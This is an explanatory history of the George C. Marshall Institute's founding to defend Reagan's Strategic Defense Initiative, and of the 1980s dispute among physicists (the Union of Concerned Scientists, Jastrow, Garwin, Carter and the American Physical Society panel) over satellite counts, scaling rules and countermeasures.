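# The George C. Marshall Institute: how eminent physicists organised against other scientists' warnings, and what the case says about divided AI researchers

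## What was the Marshall Institute, and whom was it founded to answer?

The George C. Marshall Institute was an American think tank that existed from 1984 to 2015. Three physicists, Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, founded it to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Other scientists, at least as eminent, had just told the public that such defences could not protect the country. In 1989 the institute moved into climate science, and it spent much of its remaining years disputing the evidence that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet dangerously. Its first board had only four members, but the institute mattered because three of them were eminent physicists.

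Seitz, the chairman, was a solid-state physicist, and most physicists knew his early work with Eugene Wigner. He was president of the National Academy of Sciences (NAS), an honorific academy that advises the US government, from 1962 to 1969, and then ran Rockefeller University, a biomedical research centre in New York, until 1978. Jastrow had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Columbia University. He founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York and was the first chairman of the agency's Lunar Exploration Committee. By 1984 he was professor of earth sciences at Dartmouth College and an experienced writer of popular books.

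Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, was still director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego when the institute was founded, though encyclopedias tend to call him its former director and InfluenceWatch's *George C. Marshall Institute* has him "retiring". The board list in the George C. Marshall Institute's *SDI* (1985), a booklet for the general public, gives him as director. He stepped down in 1986, and the institute's *Issues in Strategic Defense* (1988) is the first to list him as director emeritus. The founding board therefore included the serving head of a major laboratory, along with two men who had already left their most important posts. The fourth member, Karl Bendetsen, was a retired chairman of the Champion International Corporation, a paper company.

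### The shield and its critics

Reagan announced his idea on 23 March 1983, when he called on the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to find a means of making them "impotent and obsolete". The press soon named the plan Star Wars. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* gives the official description of the plan as a long-term research programme to find out whether such defences were feasible, with a possible decision on deployment in the early to mid-1990s. Most designs had several layers. The first would hit Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes in which their engines burn and all their warheads (ten on the largest missiles) are still aboard. Another would attack the warheads as they coasted through space, and a last would catch them on the way down. On paper, several mediocre layers can make a good defence. If each of three layers stops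 80 per cent of what reaches it, the share that gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, provided that a poor performance by one layer does not make the next less effective. Stopping missiles in the boost phase promised the most but was also the hardest part, because it called for lasers, particle beams or homing projectiles that could reach the Soviet missile fields within minutes of a launch. Most schemes put at least some of the equipment in orbit.

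The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which led the technical criticism, began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969. Its chairman, the MIT physicist Henry Kendall, recounted its history in an interview with Aaserud (1986), *Henry Kendall*. Hundreds of people signed up, but most soon fell away. Daniel Ford, an economist contesting the licence of a nuclear plant in Massachusetts, came to the group for technical help in 1971, and by early 1972 he and Kendall were almost the only people working under its name. They made it famous by challenging the Atomic Energy Commission over the emergency cooling of nuclear reactors. Nuclear arms became the group's main business after 1981. By late 1986 it had a budget of 3.5 million dollars and about 100,000 supporters, most of them not scientists. The board set policy, and supporters had no vote on it. When Reagan spoke, the UCS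 already had physicists studying anti-satellite weapons who could turn to missile defence at once.

The Union of Concerned Scientists published *Space-Based Missile Defense* in March 1984. Its nine signers included Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb device, and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They first assumed perfect aim, perfect mirrors, faultless software and no Soviet response. Even so, they calculated, the defence would need thousands of laser stations in low orbit. When they allowed for Soviet countermeasures, they found that faster-burning boosters, dummy missiles in fake silos and ground-hugging cruise missiles would all cost less than the means of stopping them, and that if the boost-phase layer let most missiles through, the later layers could not cope. The panel also called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals and immediate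 talks on a ban on space weapons, though it supported research within the limits of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* called the panel's verdict "unsurprising" and noted that the UCS favoured a nuclear freeze and had criticised the nuclear-power industry. It contrasted the verdict with the views of two Pentagon scientific commissions that had endorsed the Star Wars idea. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, dismissed the critics as "those Charles River boys who say it can't be done". The UCS was therefore never seen as neutral, even before anyone had organised against it.

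### From a magazine article to an institute

Jastrow had liked Reagan's speech and praised the plan in the January 1984 issue of *Commentary*, a conservative monthly. He then heard George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, say in Washington that about fifty specialists had studied missile defence for five months and thought it could probably be done. The UCS report appeared the following month. Jastrow wrote in *The War Against "Star Wars"* (*Commentary*, December 1984) that he faced two groups of experts, "equally distinguished", who contradicted each other, so he decided to look into the matter himself. He used a polar map, a pin and a sheet of celluloid to work out how many satellites a defence would need, and concluded that the UCS had overstated the number by a factor of about twenty-five. By then the UCS had partly conceded the point by cutting its own figure.

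The institute was founded in the same year. According to Oreskes (2015), in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, its original purpose was to defend SDI. Naomi Oreskes is a historian of science and the institute's best-known critic, but the institute's own publications support her on this point. She adds that the founders denied that scientists had reached a consensus, insisted that a debate was going on, and claimed equal time in the media for their side. She also holds that most American scientists and engineers opposed SDI.

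The institute described itself in loftier terms. According to its 1985 booklet, it developed "educational programs relating to fields of science with an impact on national security" and on other matters of public concern. That statement of purpose mentions neither SDI nor the UCS, although the rest of the booklet argues for SDI throughout. By 1988 the institute had replaced "national security" with "public policy". This was a little before its climate programme, which it dated to 1989 on a page quoted in *George C. Marshall Institute (GMI)*, a profile on the campaigning website DeSmog. What appears to be a copy of the institute's last home page, *Science For Better Public Policy* (2016), says the founders set it up in 1984 "to conduct technical assessments of scientific issues", which is a much larger claim than developing educational programmes.

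The George C. Marshall Institute at first produced mostly popular writing. Much of the 1985 booklet came from Jastrow's new book, *How to Make Nuclear Weapons Obsolete*. The booklet described a two-layer defence for the early 1990s, built around small homing projectiles, at a cost of 60 billion dollars, plus or minus half. It also answered the objection that a defence must be perfect to be useful. The institute argued that a shield that stopped 80 per cent of Soviet warheads would leave enough American missiles intact to destroy the main Soviet cities in reply, and that Soviet leaders, knowing this, would not attack. The UCS panel had estimated that as many as 60 million Americans would die if only 5 per cent of the missiles got through. Both statements could be true, because the two sides were partly answering different questions. The UCS had judged SDI against the promise by Reagan and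 his defence secretary to protect the population, while the institute was defending a more modest scheme to protect the missiles.

The institute also produced reports and films and held training seminars on the merits of SDI, according to bleu255's *1985 book "How to Make Nuclear Weapons Obsolete" by Robert Jastrow*, a web page that summarises *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway. In 1986, when public television stations were preparing a programme on SDI, Jastrow and the board urged station managers to include other views, citing the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 federal rule that required broadcasters to air contrasting opinions on public controversies. The institute's material reached the White House, where an aide, Max Green, had both the booklet and Jastrow's *Commentary* article in his files on SDI. In 1987 the institute published a technical panel's report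 on missile defence in the 1990s. *The Case for Deploying SDI in the 1990's*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a much bigger conservative think tank, took its numbers of interceptors and radars for one layer of the defence from "the Marshall Institute study".

### Why the names counted

Hardly any senators or readers of *Commentary* could work out how many satellites must orbit the earth to keep enough of them over Siberia, so they had to rely on someone else's judgment. A person or body can be called a credibility anchor if their scientific standing leads outsiders to accept a claim they cannot check themselves. Bethe was one for the UCS, as Seitz was for the institute. On the page listing the board, the institute's booklet prints "Past President, National Academy of Sciences" under "Chairman". The NAS had not endorsed the booklet, but a reader who trusted the academy could still extend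 some of that trust to its former president.

An anchor's standing doesn't have to come from the subject in dispute. Seitz had earned his in the physics of solids, and Bethe had won his Nobel Prize for explaining how stars produce energy. Both had long experience of advising on weapons, but a layman couldn't tell from their reputations whose satellite calculation was correct. That made Jastrow's phrase about two equally distinguished groups good rhetoric. If the anchors on each side are equally eminent, an outsider is no closer to knowing whom to believe, which helps whichever side gains from doubt.

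The institute was also a rival expert body, meaning an organisation that credentialed people set up to contest the conclusions of another. The term is neutral, because a rival body can correct a complacent authority or cast doubt on a sound finding. The UCS had been one a decade earlier, when a few technically trained people from outside the government challenged the Atomic Energy Commission's experts. Kendall was proud of that work and told Aaserud that some problems can't be solved any other way. One has to assess a rival body's arguments to know which role it is playing, and outsiders turned to credibility anchors because they could not assess the arguments themselves.

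### Kinds of expert report

It helps to know how experts produced a report, because reports that look alike can have very different histories. A government agency or Congress usually requests a National Academy of Sciences (NAS) study. The academy then appoints a committee, mostly through its operating arm, the National Research Council, and tries to balance the members' expertise and views. Members serve unpaid and work towards a text they can all sign. Other scientists review the draft before the academy publishes it. This process doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a strong chairman can do much to shape the summary, but the people who request the study do not choose who writes it.

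Kendall openly described to Aaserud how the UCS, an advocacy group, works. The board and senior staff choose a topic, invite three to ten people they know and think competent, and publish the result. They may then collect signatures from thousands of other scientists in support of a statement. The main check comes after publication, when opponents search the work for faults, and Kendall thought a serious blunder could destroy a group like his. He could recall one or two errors in the group's history, one of which Jastrow had attacked in print two years earlier.

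The American Physical Society (APS), the professional body of US physicists, draws its members from weapons laboratories as well as universities, so a careless study would embarrass it in front of the people best able to find the mistake. It therefore has good reason to stay close to the physics and leave policy to others, as its panel on directed-energy weapons largely did in 1987. Congress also had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which usually chose advisers who disagreed with one another. The panel for its missile-defence report included both Seitz and Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary and a prominent opponent of SDI.

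By this measure, the institute's 1985 booklet belongs with the UCS report rather than with anything from the NAS, even though the institute's chairman had once presided over the NAS. The institute chose the subject, drew on its own director's book and published the result itself. But the UCS panel set out its assumptions and findings at length, so other physicists could attack them, as Jastrow did. The booklet, which compares the defence to "a keg of nails" in a warhead's path, gave specialists much less to evaluate.

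### The disputes in order, 1983 to 2015

- March 1983: Reagan calls for a defence against nuclear missiles.
- October 1983: An NAS committee under Nierenberg publishes *Changing Climate*, a report on carbon dioxide.
- December 1983: Sagan and four colleagues warn in *Science* that smoke from a nuclear war could chill the planet, the "nuclear winter".
- March 1984: The UCS publishes its report against SDI, and later in the year Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg found the institute.
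- 1986: Climate modellers reduce the predicted nuclear cooling, while other critics attack the original paper outright.
- 1987: The APS publishes its study of directed-energy weapons, and the institute publishes its own case for early deployment.
- 1989: The institute opens its climate programme with a report that points to the sun as a cause of warming.
- 1994: Seitz, in a paper for the institute, questions the dangers of ozone-depleting chemicals and of second-hand tobacco smoke.
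- 1995: The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments, concludes that the evidence points to a human influence on climate.
- June 1996: Seitz charges in the *Wall Street Journal* that the IPCC's report was improperly altered after scientists had reviewed it.
- 1998: Seitz lends his name to the Oregon Petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set limits on greenhouse gases.
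- February 2005: The institute co-sponsors a congressional briefing at which Senator James Inhofe attacks the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures.
- 2015: The institute closes.

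## How many satellites would a missile shield need?

Jastrow wrote that the whole Star Wars plan depended on the number of satellites. Each laser station would cost a billion dollars or more, so thousands would be unaffordable, but a hundred might fit within the government's planned spending on strategic forces. He and the UCS physicists argued over the number through the winter of 1984–85. The Reagan Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II*, a folder from the White House files, contains his *Commentary* article, the letters the magazine printed about it in March 1985, and his replies. Much of the dispute was about arithmetic, and on those points it is possible to tell who was right.

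### Why most of the lasers are in the wrong place

Both sides agreed that a defence of cities would have to begin with boost-phase interception, which means destroying missiles while their boosters are still burning. A booster is large, fragile and bright in the infrared. After it burns out, a carrier called the bus releases the warheads one by one, along with any decoys, and the defence then faces many targets instead of one. Only a weapon in space has a line of sight to a missile rising over Siberia, because the earth is round.

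*Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, a *Scientific American* article by Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), considers a chemical laser with an output of 25 megawatts and a mirror 10 metres across. Even with a perfect mirror, its 2.7-micrometre beam would spread to a spot about 80 centimetres across at a distance of 3,000 kilometres. A hardened booster might withstand 200 megajoules per square metre, roughly enough to evaporate three millimetres of carbon, and the physicists calculated that the laser would have to hold its beam on one spot for seven seconds. In 100 seconds, it could destroy about fourteen missiles at that range. Nobody had such a laser, though the Pentagon hoped to demonstrate a two-megawatt version by 1987.

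A satellite in low orbit can't stay over Siberia. It circles the earth in about an hour and a half while the earth turns beneath it, and it passes close to any given silo only twice a day. If lasers were spread evenly over a sphere 1,000 kilometres up, only about 4 per cent of them would be within 3,000 kilometres of a given silo at any moment. Designers can raise that share by choosing orbits that concentrate satellites over the northern latitudes. The Soviet missile fields also stretched along an arc of some 5,000 miles, so a laser too far from one field might be close to another. The two sides hardly differed about orbits. For mirrors with a range of 3,000 kilometres, Bethe and colleagues assumed that six would be out of position for every one in position. Jastrow gave nearly the same ratio when he told a correspondent that about a dozen satellites in a fleet of 100 would be over the missile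 fields at any time.

### The competing counts

The other main critic was Ashton Carter, a physicist at MIT who had been an analyst at the Pentagon. He wrote *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a background paper that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published in April 1984 as a starting point for a longer study. He concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to base public expectations or national policy on. Jastrow relied on specialists at Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

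All the estimates were based on much the same attack, in which the Soviet Union launched its 1,400 land-based missiles at once and had done little or nothing to help them survive. According to Jastrow, they were also based on much the same laser. Yet the highest estimate of the number of satellites needed was more than twenty-five times the lowest.

| Satellites | Who gave the figure | What lay behind it |
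|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | UCS panel, March 1984 | All the missiles in one spot; no allowance for quicker kills at short range |
| 800 | UCS testimony, April 1984 | Missiles spread along the 5,000-mile arc |
| 300 | Bethe and colleagues, October 1984 | Quicker kills at short range taken into account |
| 160 | Carter's OTA paper, as Jastrow reported it | Satellites travelling in bunches |
| 200 | Jastrow, December 1984 | Fifty evenly spaced orbits with four satellites in each |
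| 90 | Livermore, as Jastrow reported it | Satellites spaced evenly along their orbits; 45 might do at low altitude |

Jastrow's own estimate of 200 satellites came from his map and sheet of celluloid, which can show whether a satellite will be overhead but not how many missiles it will destroy while there. He suspected that fewer than 100 would be enough but admitted he couldn't prove it, so the lower figure depended on calculations done on Livermore's computers.

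Livermore's result depended on its assumptions too. The UCS physicists pointed out that one of the laboratory's reports, by C. T. Cunningham, assumed boosters half as hard as the baseline of the Fletcher panel, the Defense Department team that had assessed missile defence for Reagan. A booster twice as hard takes twice as long to destroy. The UCS physicists said there was no "right" number, because so much about the weapons and the attack was unknown. Jastrow replied, correctly, that the specific problem they had set themselves had a right answer and that they had got it wrong. By the end of 1984, though, the gap had nearly closed. Jastrow gave Garwin's latest figure as 162, less than twice Livermore's 90, and he had written that a factor of two hardly counts among theoretical physicists.

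### The two mistakes

Besides its mistake about the fleet, the UCS panel made one about the neutral particle beam, a weapon that fires fast hydrogen atoms to wreck a missile's electronics. The panel calculated that the accelerator would weigh 40,000 tons, about a thousand times the planned weight of NASA's space station. The actual figure is about 25 tons, and Jastrow called this a mistake "by a cool factor of 1,600". The panel had assumed that a broad beam needs a broad accelerator, but a small accelerator can produce a narrow beam that widens afterwards.

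Garwin corrected both errors before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 24 April 1984, five weeks after the UCS issued its report. Donald Kerr, the director of Los Alamos, had just explained the errors to the same senators. Kerr also said that the UCS had done the country a service by raising the problems of countermeasures and vulnerability.

Jastrow thought the correction was evasive. He quoted Garwin as saying only that the beam could grow after leaving the small accelerator, and complained that no senator could have gathered from this that the figure had fallen from 40,000 tons to 25. The physicists replied that he had left off the end of the sentence, "saving a great deal of weight". Jastrow said the phrase was not in the stenographic transcript, which he had in front of him. Both could have been right. According to the physicists, the stenotypist had missed a line, which the printed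 record restored with "weight" misprinted as "height". As Jastrow observed, even the full sentence would not have shown the senators how large the error was.

The UCS group therefore corrected itself quickly and publicly, but in a way that few people would notice. When Bethe and his co-authors gave the figure of 300 in *Scientific American* that October, they did not mention that their panel had published a figure of 2,400 in March. Months after the report came out, the popular magazine *Science 84* was still printing the higher figure. Jastrow had a legitimate grievance. His own figure of 25 tons also needed correcting, because it covered only the accelerator, not the magnets for widening and aiming the beam, which the physicists said were far heavier.

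He did not accuse them of lying. He wrote that a theorist who gets the answer he expects checks it a little less carefully than one who gets a surprise, and that these theorists already believed missile defence was a terrible idea. This is a sensible explanation of how honest people make biased mistakes, and it fits the two errors that the group admitted. But he went too far in claiming that all the errors and omissions made the shield look worse. In March the Union of Concerned Scientists had estimated that the power stations for a system of ground-based lasers would cost some 40 billion dollars. By October Bethe and his co-authors had raised the figure to more than 100 billion, so the earlier estimate had made the shield look better, as had the panel's assumption of perfect aim.

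### Square root or direct proportion

A more important question was how many satellites the United States would have to add if the Soviet Union built more missiles. Carter had assumed that the number of satellites would rise in proportion to the number of missiles. Jastrow answered with a rule from Los Alamos, where G. H. Canavan had written a paper on the size of satellite fleets in August 1984. According to the rule, the fleet has to grow only as the square root of the number of missiles.

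The rule follows from the spreading of the beam. At twice the distance the same light covers four times the area, so a kill takes four times as long. Call the time kr², where r is the distance and k depends on the laser and the hardness of the booster. Suppose that N missiles lie evenly across an area A and that s satellites are above them at the moment of launch, each attacking the missiles nearest to it. Each satellite then has a patch of area A/s, with N/s missiles in it. If the satellites fly low and the patches are roughly round, the average value of r² within a patch is A/(2πs). To clear its patch, a satellite needs

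(N/s) × kA/(2πs) = kNA/(2πs²)

seconds. This has to fit into T, the time before the boosters burn out, so the defence needs s = √(kNA/2πT). Four times as many missiles call for twice as many satellites. Each extra satellite helps in two ways, because it leaves the others with fewer missiles to attack and brings those missiles closer.

Put every missile at one launch site and the second advantage disappears. A new satellite will on average be no nearer to the site than the old ones were, so it takes twice the fleet to destroy twice as many missiles. Start with 100 satellites against 1,400 missiles, and let the Soviet Union build up to 5,600. The defence needs 200 satellites if the new silos are scattered like the old ones, but 400 if all the silos are in one place. (The fleet as a whole is larger than the number on station, but by a constant factor, so the same rules apply to it.)

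Carter objected that the square root holds only if the missiles cover an enormous area and the satellites fly at the same height as the missiles. A satellite at height h can never get closer to its target than h, however many others share the work. Garwin, whose analysis appeared in *Nature* in 1985, added the time a laser needs to swing from one target to the next. With that time written as τ, the condition becomes

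T = (N/s) × [kA/(2πs) + kh² + τ]

The first term in the brackets produces the square root, and the other two produce direct proportion. With the laser described in *Scientific American*, a missile 1,000 kilometres directly below would take about 0.8 seconds to destroy, and one 300 kilometres below would take less than a tenth of a second. Garwin allowed three seconds for re-aiming, which is longer than the beam would need to destroy any target within about 2,000 kilometres. The UCS physicists said he had shown that the square-root rule held only under "highly artificial" circumstances. Jastrow replied that Garwin's paper confirmed the rule when re-aiming was quick, and that the programme's designers were trying to cut re-aiming time to a tenth of a second. Both statements are consistent with the equation. But nobody had built a mirror system that could re-aim so fast, and Jastrow hoped that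 research on coatings that steer the beam electronically would make it possible.

Carter and Jastrow each claimed support from Livermore, and Jastrow could quote figures. Cunningham had calculated that 60 satellites at an altitude of 300 kilometres would stop 97 per cent of the missiles launched from 1,400 silos, and that 90 would stop the same share from 2,800. For the larger number of silos, the square-root rule predicts 85 satellites and direct proportion predicts 120. The low orbits and widely scattered silos in this calculation favoured the rule, but were not absurd assumptions.

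Bethe, Garwin and their co-signers chose conditions that favoured the attacker. They assumed that the Soviets would place 3,000 new missiles in a single cluster, each small, fast-burning and armed with three warheads. Cunningham had estimated that 120 lasers were needed against 1,400 missiles in one place, with 150 seconds to shoot at them. The new missiles would allow only 40 seconds, so the number of lasers needed rose to 120 × (3,000/1,400) × (150/40), or 964. At Jastrow's price, the United States would have to spend nearly a trillion dollars on satellites to counter missiles that cost about 50 billion.

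Jastrow replied that no Soviet planner would put the missiles in one place. If they were, either their warheads would reach different targets at different times, spoiling a surprise attack, or the launches would have to be staggered, letting the lasers destroy the missiles one by one. Scattering the silos would cut the number of satellites needed to about a third. If the missiles also burned for 180 seconds, like the new American MX, he needed only 88 satellites. His reply on clustering is persuasive, but most of the reduction from 964 to 88 comes from the longer burn, and his opponents had been warning about a short one.

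The price of a missile mattered more than the choice of scaling rule. In the fourfold build-up above, the Soviet Union buys 4,200 missiles, and the United States buys 100 extra satellites under the square-root rule or 300 under direct proportion. At a billion dollars a satellite, the defender spends less than the attacker if a missile costs more than about 24 million dollars under the square-root rule, or 71 million under direct proportion. The UCS physicists and Jastrow both estimated the price from American missiles rather than Soviet ones. The physicists used projections for a small missile called Midgetman and got about 17 million. Jastrow used the MX and got between 130 and 330 million. Under both rules, the attacker spends less at the physicists' price and the defender spends less at Jastrow's.

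In the summer of 1984, OTA had tried to end part of this argument by asking three eminent outsiders to review the criticisms of Carter's paper. One was Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. The panel found no substance in the criticisms. Jastrow was unpersuaded. Los Alamos had produced 57 pages of detailed objections, and he said the panel had not offered a single technical argument in reply. If he was right, Congress had to rely on the panel's reputation when it needed a calculation.

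### Three layers of 80 per cent

Jastrow's article also relied on the calculation that three such layers would let through only 0.8 per cent of an attack. Each superpower could launch about 10,000 warheads, so about 80 would arrive, provided that each layer stopped 80 per cent of the warheads that reached it, however many there were.

A layer with a limited number of shots can destroy only a limited number of warheads, however many reach it. Suppose engineers build the second layer to destroy 1,600 of the 2,000 warheads they expect to reach it, and the third to destroy 320 of the remaining 400. If the boost-phase layer then stops only half of the 10,000 warheads in the attack, 5,000 reach the second layer. Jastrow's method still gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, which is 200 warheads. With limited shots, 3,400 warheads get past the second layer and 3,080 get past the third. These figures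 illustrate the UCS panel's warning about the later layers.

The layers would also share computers and communications. If a shared fault had a one-in-ten chance of disabling all three layers, the average leakage would rise from 0.8 per cent to nearly 11 per cent. Nobody knew the real odds, and only a nuclear war could have tested the full system. Jastrow conceded that preparing the software was among the tasks that would determine how quickly the programme progressed.

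Jastrow was harder on Carter's estimate for the last layer, which called for 280,000 interceptor missiles when professionals thought 5,000 at most would do. Carter had assumed that the Soviet Union might fire its whole force at any one of a thousand defended areas. Jastrow asked why it would fire thousands of warheads at a single silo. Carter replied that he had calculated what a completely leakproof defence would need, to show that the aim was absurd. That is a fair justification for the calculation, but it means the figure can't be used to estimate the cost of a shield that lets some warheads through.

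### What the Soviet Union could do about it

*Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment's longer study, had both Garwin and Carter among its advisers. It split the technical question into whether engineers could scale up the lasers, sensors and computers and combine them into weapons, and whether those weapons would still work against an opponent determined to defeat them. The American Physical Society's panel took up the first question for beam weapons in 1987. The critics' case rested mainly on the second, which had little to do with the satellite counts.

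Their best argument was that the Soviet Union could build boosters that burned out faster. The engines of the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, burned for about 300 seconds and those of the MX for 180. Bethe and colleagues described a version of the MX that would burn out in 50 seconds at an altitude of 90 kilometres, where the air would still protect it from X-rays and particle beams. A study for the Fletcher panel had found that a missile could finish its boost and release its warheads within 60 seconds while giving up no more than 20 per cent of its payload. Jastrow put the loss at a quarter to a third. He added that a particle beam could still hit the bus after burnout, and that the Fletcher panel did not expect the Soviet Union to have such missiles before the next century. But the administration did not plan to deploy a shield until near the end of the century, so the delay would have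 done little to help the defence.

A press clipping in the Reagan Library (2025) shows the same disagreement inside the programme. SDI officials had ordered a study, and an analyst working on it said that faster-burning Soviet missiles would leave the defence much less time to shoot, and that the new SS-24 could carry its ten warheads on two buses instead of one. The officials accepted his technical assumptions and disputed only how soon the Soviet Union could make the changes.

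Fast-burning boosters would most undermine the X-ray laser, a device powered by a nuclear explosion that would also destroy it. Its supporters wanted to launch it from submarines when an attack began. From the northern Indian Ocean, it would have to climb at least 940 kilometres to have a line of sight to a missile like the MX at burnout, which would take about 120 seconds even with an ideal rocket. It would arrive too late against a missile that burned out in 60 seconds. Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist, answered that there were better launch sites and that the critics had heard the rebuttal in classified meetings, where none of them had contested it. Jastrow suggested the eastern Mediterranean and the Sea of Japan. Readers could measure the distances on a map but had no way to verify Wood's account of the meetings.

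Jastrow's case was stronger against some of the simpler countermeasures. He wrote that spinning a missile to spread the heat would multiply the time needed to destroy it by about three at most, and would make no difference if the laser fired in pulses timed to the spin. But by the square-root rule, tripling the time per kill would still raise the number of satellites he thought necessary from 90 to nearly 160.

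Decoys were a more serious problem. A bus could release a hundred empty balloons weighing only 10 kilograms in total, and hide its warheads in others that looked the same. Jastrow proposed to tap every balloon with a pulse of laser light and measure its recoil, since an empty balloon would recoil faster than one holding a warhead. The physics is sound, but if all 1,400 missiles got through the boost phase, the defence would have to find, tap and follow at least 140,000 objects in under half an hour, and Jastrow did not show that it could. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, had told Congress that more missiles and "decoys, decoys, decoys, decoys" could overcome any defensive system.

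The satellites were easy targets. An attacker could put a cloud of pellets into the same orbit in the opposite direction, and they would hit a laser station at about 16 kilometres a second. At that speed a one-ounce pellet can go through 15 centimetres of steel. Jastrow replied that a satellite, being weightless in orbit, could carry heavy armour, guns and manoeuvring rockets, which a missile could not. He also endorsed a reader's point that an attack on the fleet would give the United States warning. But he did not add the cost of the armour's weight to his figure of a billion dollars a station, and he took no account of the critics' point that small fleets are more vulnerable than large ones. If 90 satellites are enough and about a dozen are in range when the missiles rise, the attacker has to disable only about a dozen. The Fletcher panel, whose work the administration relied on, had called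 the survival of the components a critical issue and said that the technologies and tactics to ensure it "remain to be worked out".

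## Could a learned society settle the missile-defence dispute?

The argument over satellites left Congress with two sets of eminent physicists and no way to choose between them. In May 1985 the UCS tried to win the argument by showing how many scientists opposed SDI. It had signed up about 1,000, including 700 members of the NAS and 54 Nobel laureates, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, and it bought television spots and a full page in the *New York Times*. The advertisement said that there was "not a shred of scientific evidence" that the programme would work, and that it was militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and morally repugnant. A Nobel Prize gives its holder no special authority on the last three points.

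Arno Penzias of Bell Laboratories refused to sign, though Robert Wilson, the colleague with whom he had shared the 1978 Nobel physics prize, did. Penzias found the statement "more polemic than science" and said it would be dishonest to use his credentials to take a position on a research programme he hadn't studied. His objection was fair. Bethe and Garwin had worked on the problem closely, but most of the 1,000 signers probably hadn't, and readers of the advertisement could not tell who had done calculations and who was trusting colleagues. But his rule that scientists should await the data was hard to follow, because the programme would cost 26 billion dollars over five years and Congress had to vote on the money before the data came in.

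SDI officials also wanted endorsements. One official, James Ionson, claimed that university participation would add "prestige and credibility" to the programme and make Congress more generous. MIT's president, Paul Gray, replied that SDI was using universities as political instruments, and said, "This university will not be so used". Thousands of academic scientists later signed a pledge to refuse SDI money.

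### The physicists' panel

The American Physical Society (APS) instead convened a study group, because of what Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, called the "divergence of views within the scientific community". The group was to examine lasers and particle beams, the weapons that everyone expected to be central to the shield, and write an unclassified report that outsiders could use. Private sources paid for all of it, according to the press release in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a dossier from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the programme.

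Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group. It had 17 members, counting its executive officer and its consultant. Several were professors, and others worked at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, the military academy at West Point and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where SDI funded about a quarter of the research. The six reviewers included Michael May of Livermore and Charles Townes, who had already helped judge the criticisms of Carter's paper. Neither the UCS report nor the institute's booklet had such a mixed group of signatories.

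The members received classified briefings, which gave them an advantage over most critics of SDI but also gave SDIO some power over the text. In September 1986 they submitted a report they thought was unclassified. In December, according to Physics Today (1987), SDIO told them it considered roughly half of it classified. The office cleared an amended version in April 1987, with some Soviet countermeasures left out, and the APS released the 424-page report on 23 April.

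The group's main finding was that "even in the best of circumstances" it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether beam weapons could be effective and survive an attack. No one could make an informed decision before then. Patel told reporters, "We did not say whether it will work because we don't know" (Physics Today, 1987).

Existing technology fell far short of what the weapons would need. Excimer lasers, which fire ultraviolet light, had produced about 10 kilojoules in a pulse, but a weapon on the ground would need at least 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much. Engineers had guided an electron beam through a laser-made channel for 95 metres, but it might have to travel more than 1,000 kilometres to destroy a missile. The largest mirrors would need between 10,000 and 100,000 small actuators to adjust their surfaces and correct for distortion, but the systems on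 the market could control only several hundred.

Bloembergen and colleagues also pointed out that a laser too weak to stop missiles could still destroy satellites. A satellite follows a known orbit, so an attacker has far longer to shoot at it, often from closer range. Progress with lasers might therefore help attackers before it helped defenders. This strengthened the UCS's earlier argument about vulnerability, which people from the weapons laboratories had now endorsed.

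But the group had not studied projectile weapons, costs or software. Physics Today's *Postscript* (1987) describes a letter in which George Pake, the chairman of the reviewers, noted that by the time the group finished, SDIO had turned to projectiles for its first deployment. The political argument had by then moved from the long-term version of the shield, which the APS had spent 21 months studying, to the near-term one.

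### A former president attacks the society

On 19 May 1987 Seitz went to Capitol Hill with Lowell Wood of Livermore to brief Republican members of the House. He was chairman of SDI's scientific advisory committee and a former president of both the APS and the NAS. His prepared statement lists all three posts but doesn't mention the Marshall Institute. He called the report "not worthy of serious consideration" and said its errors were as large as a factor of 100 and always made the defence look harder than it was. He also compared the society's editorial standards to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis.

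Two days later the Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987) called on the APS to withdraw the study. It described Seitz's remarks as "perhaps the most damaging", though he had given no calculations. Wood and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos had provided those. Like Jastrow in 1984, both suggested that physicists who expect a gloomy answer don't check it carefully enough. They also complained that two of the six reviewers had publicly opposed SDI and that two more had privately expressed doubts. Canavan later disowned the political remarks, which appear in a joint statement bearing his name, and told Physics Today (1987) that the fault lay "not in the panel's politics but in its math".

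That November, Canavan debated ten technical points in print with the study's two leaders. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) shows how far each side's position had changed since the spring.

| Quantity | Study group, April | Wood and Canavan, May | Study group, November | Canavan, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in chemical-laser power required | 100 times | Less than 10 times | 20 times | Within 3 times |
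| Electricity to fire a particle beam | 1,000 MW | 30 MW | 200 MW | 30 to 80 MW |
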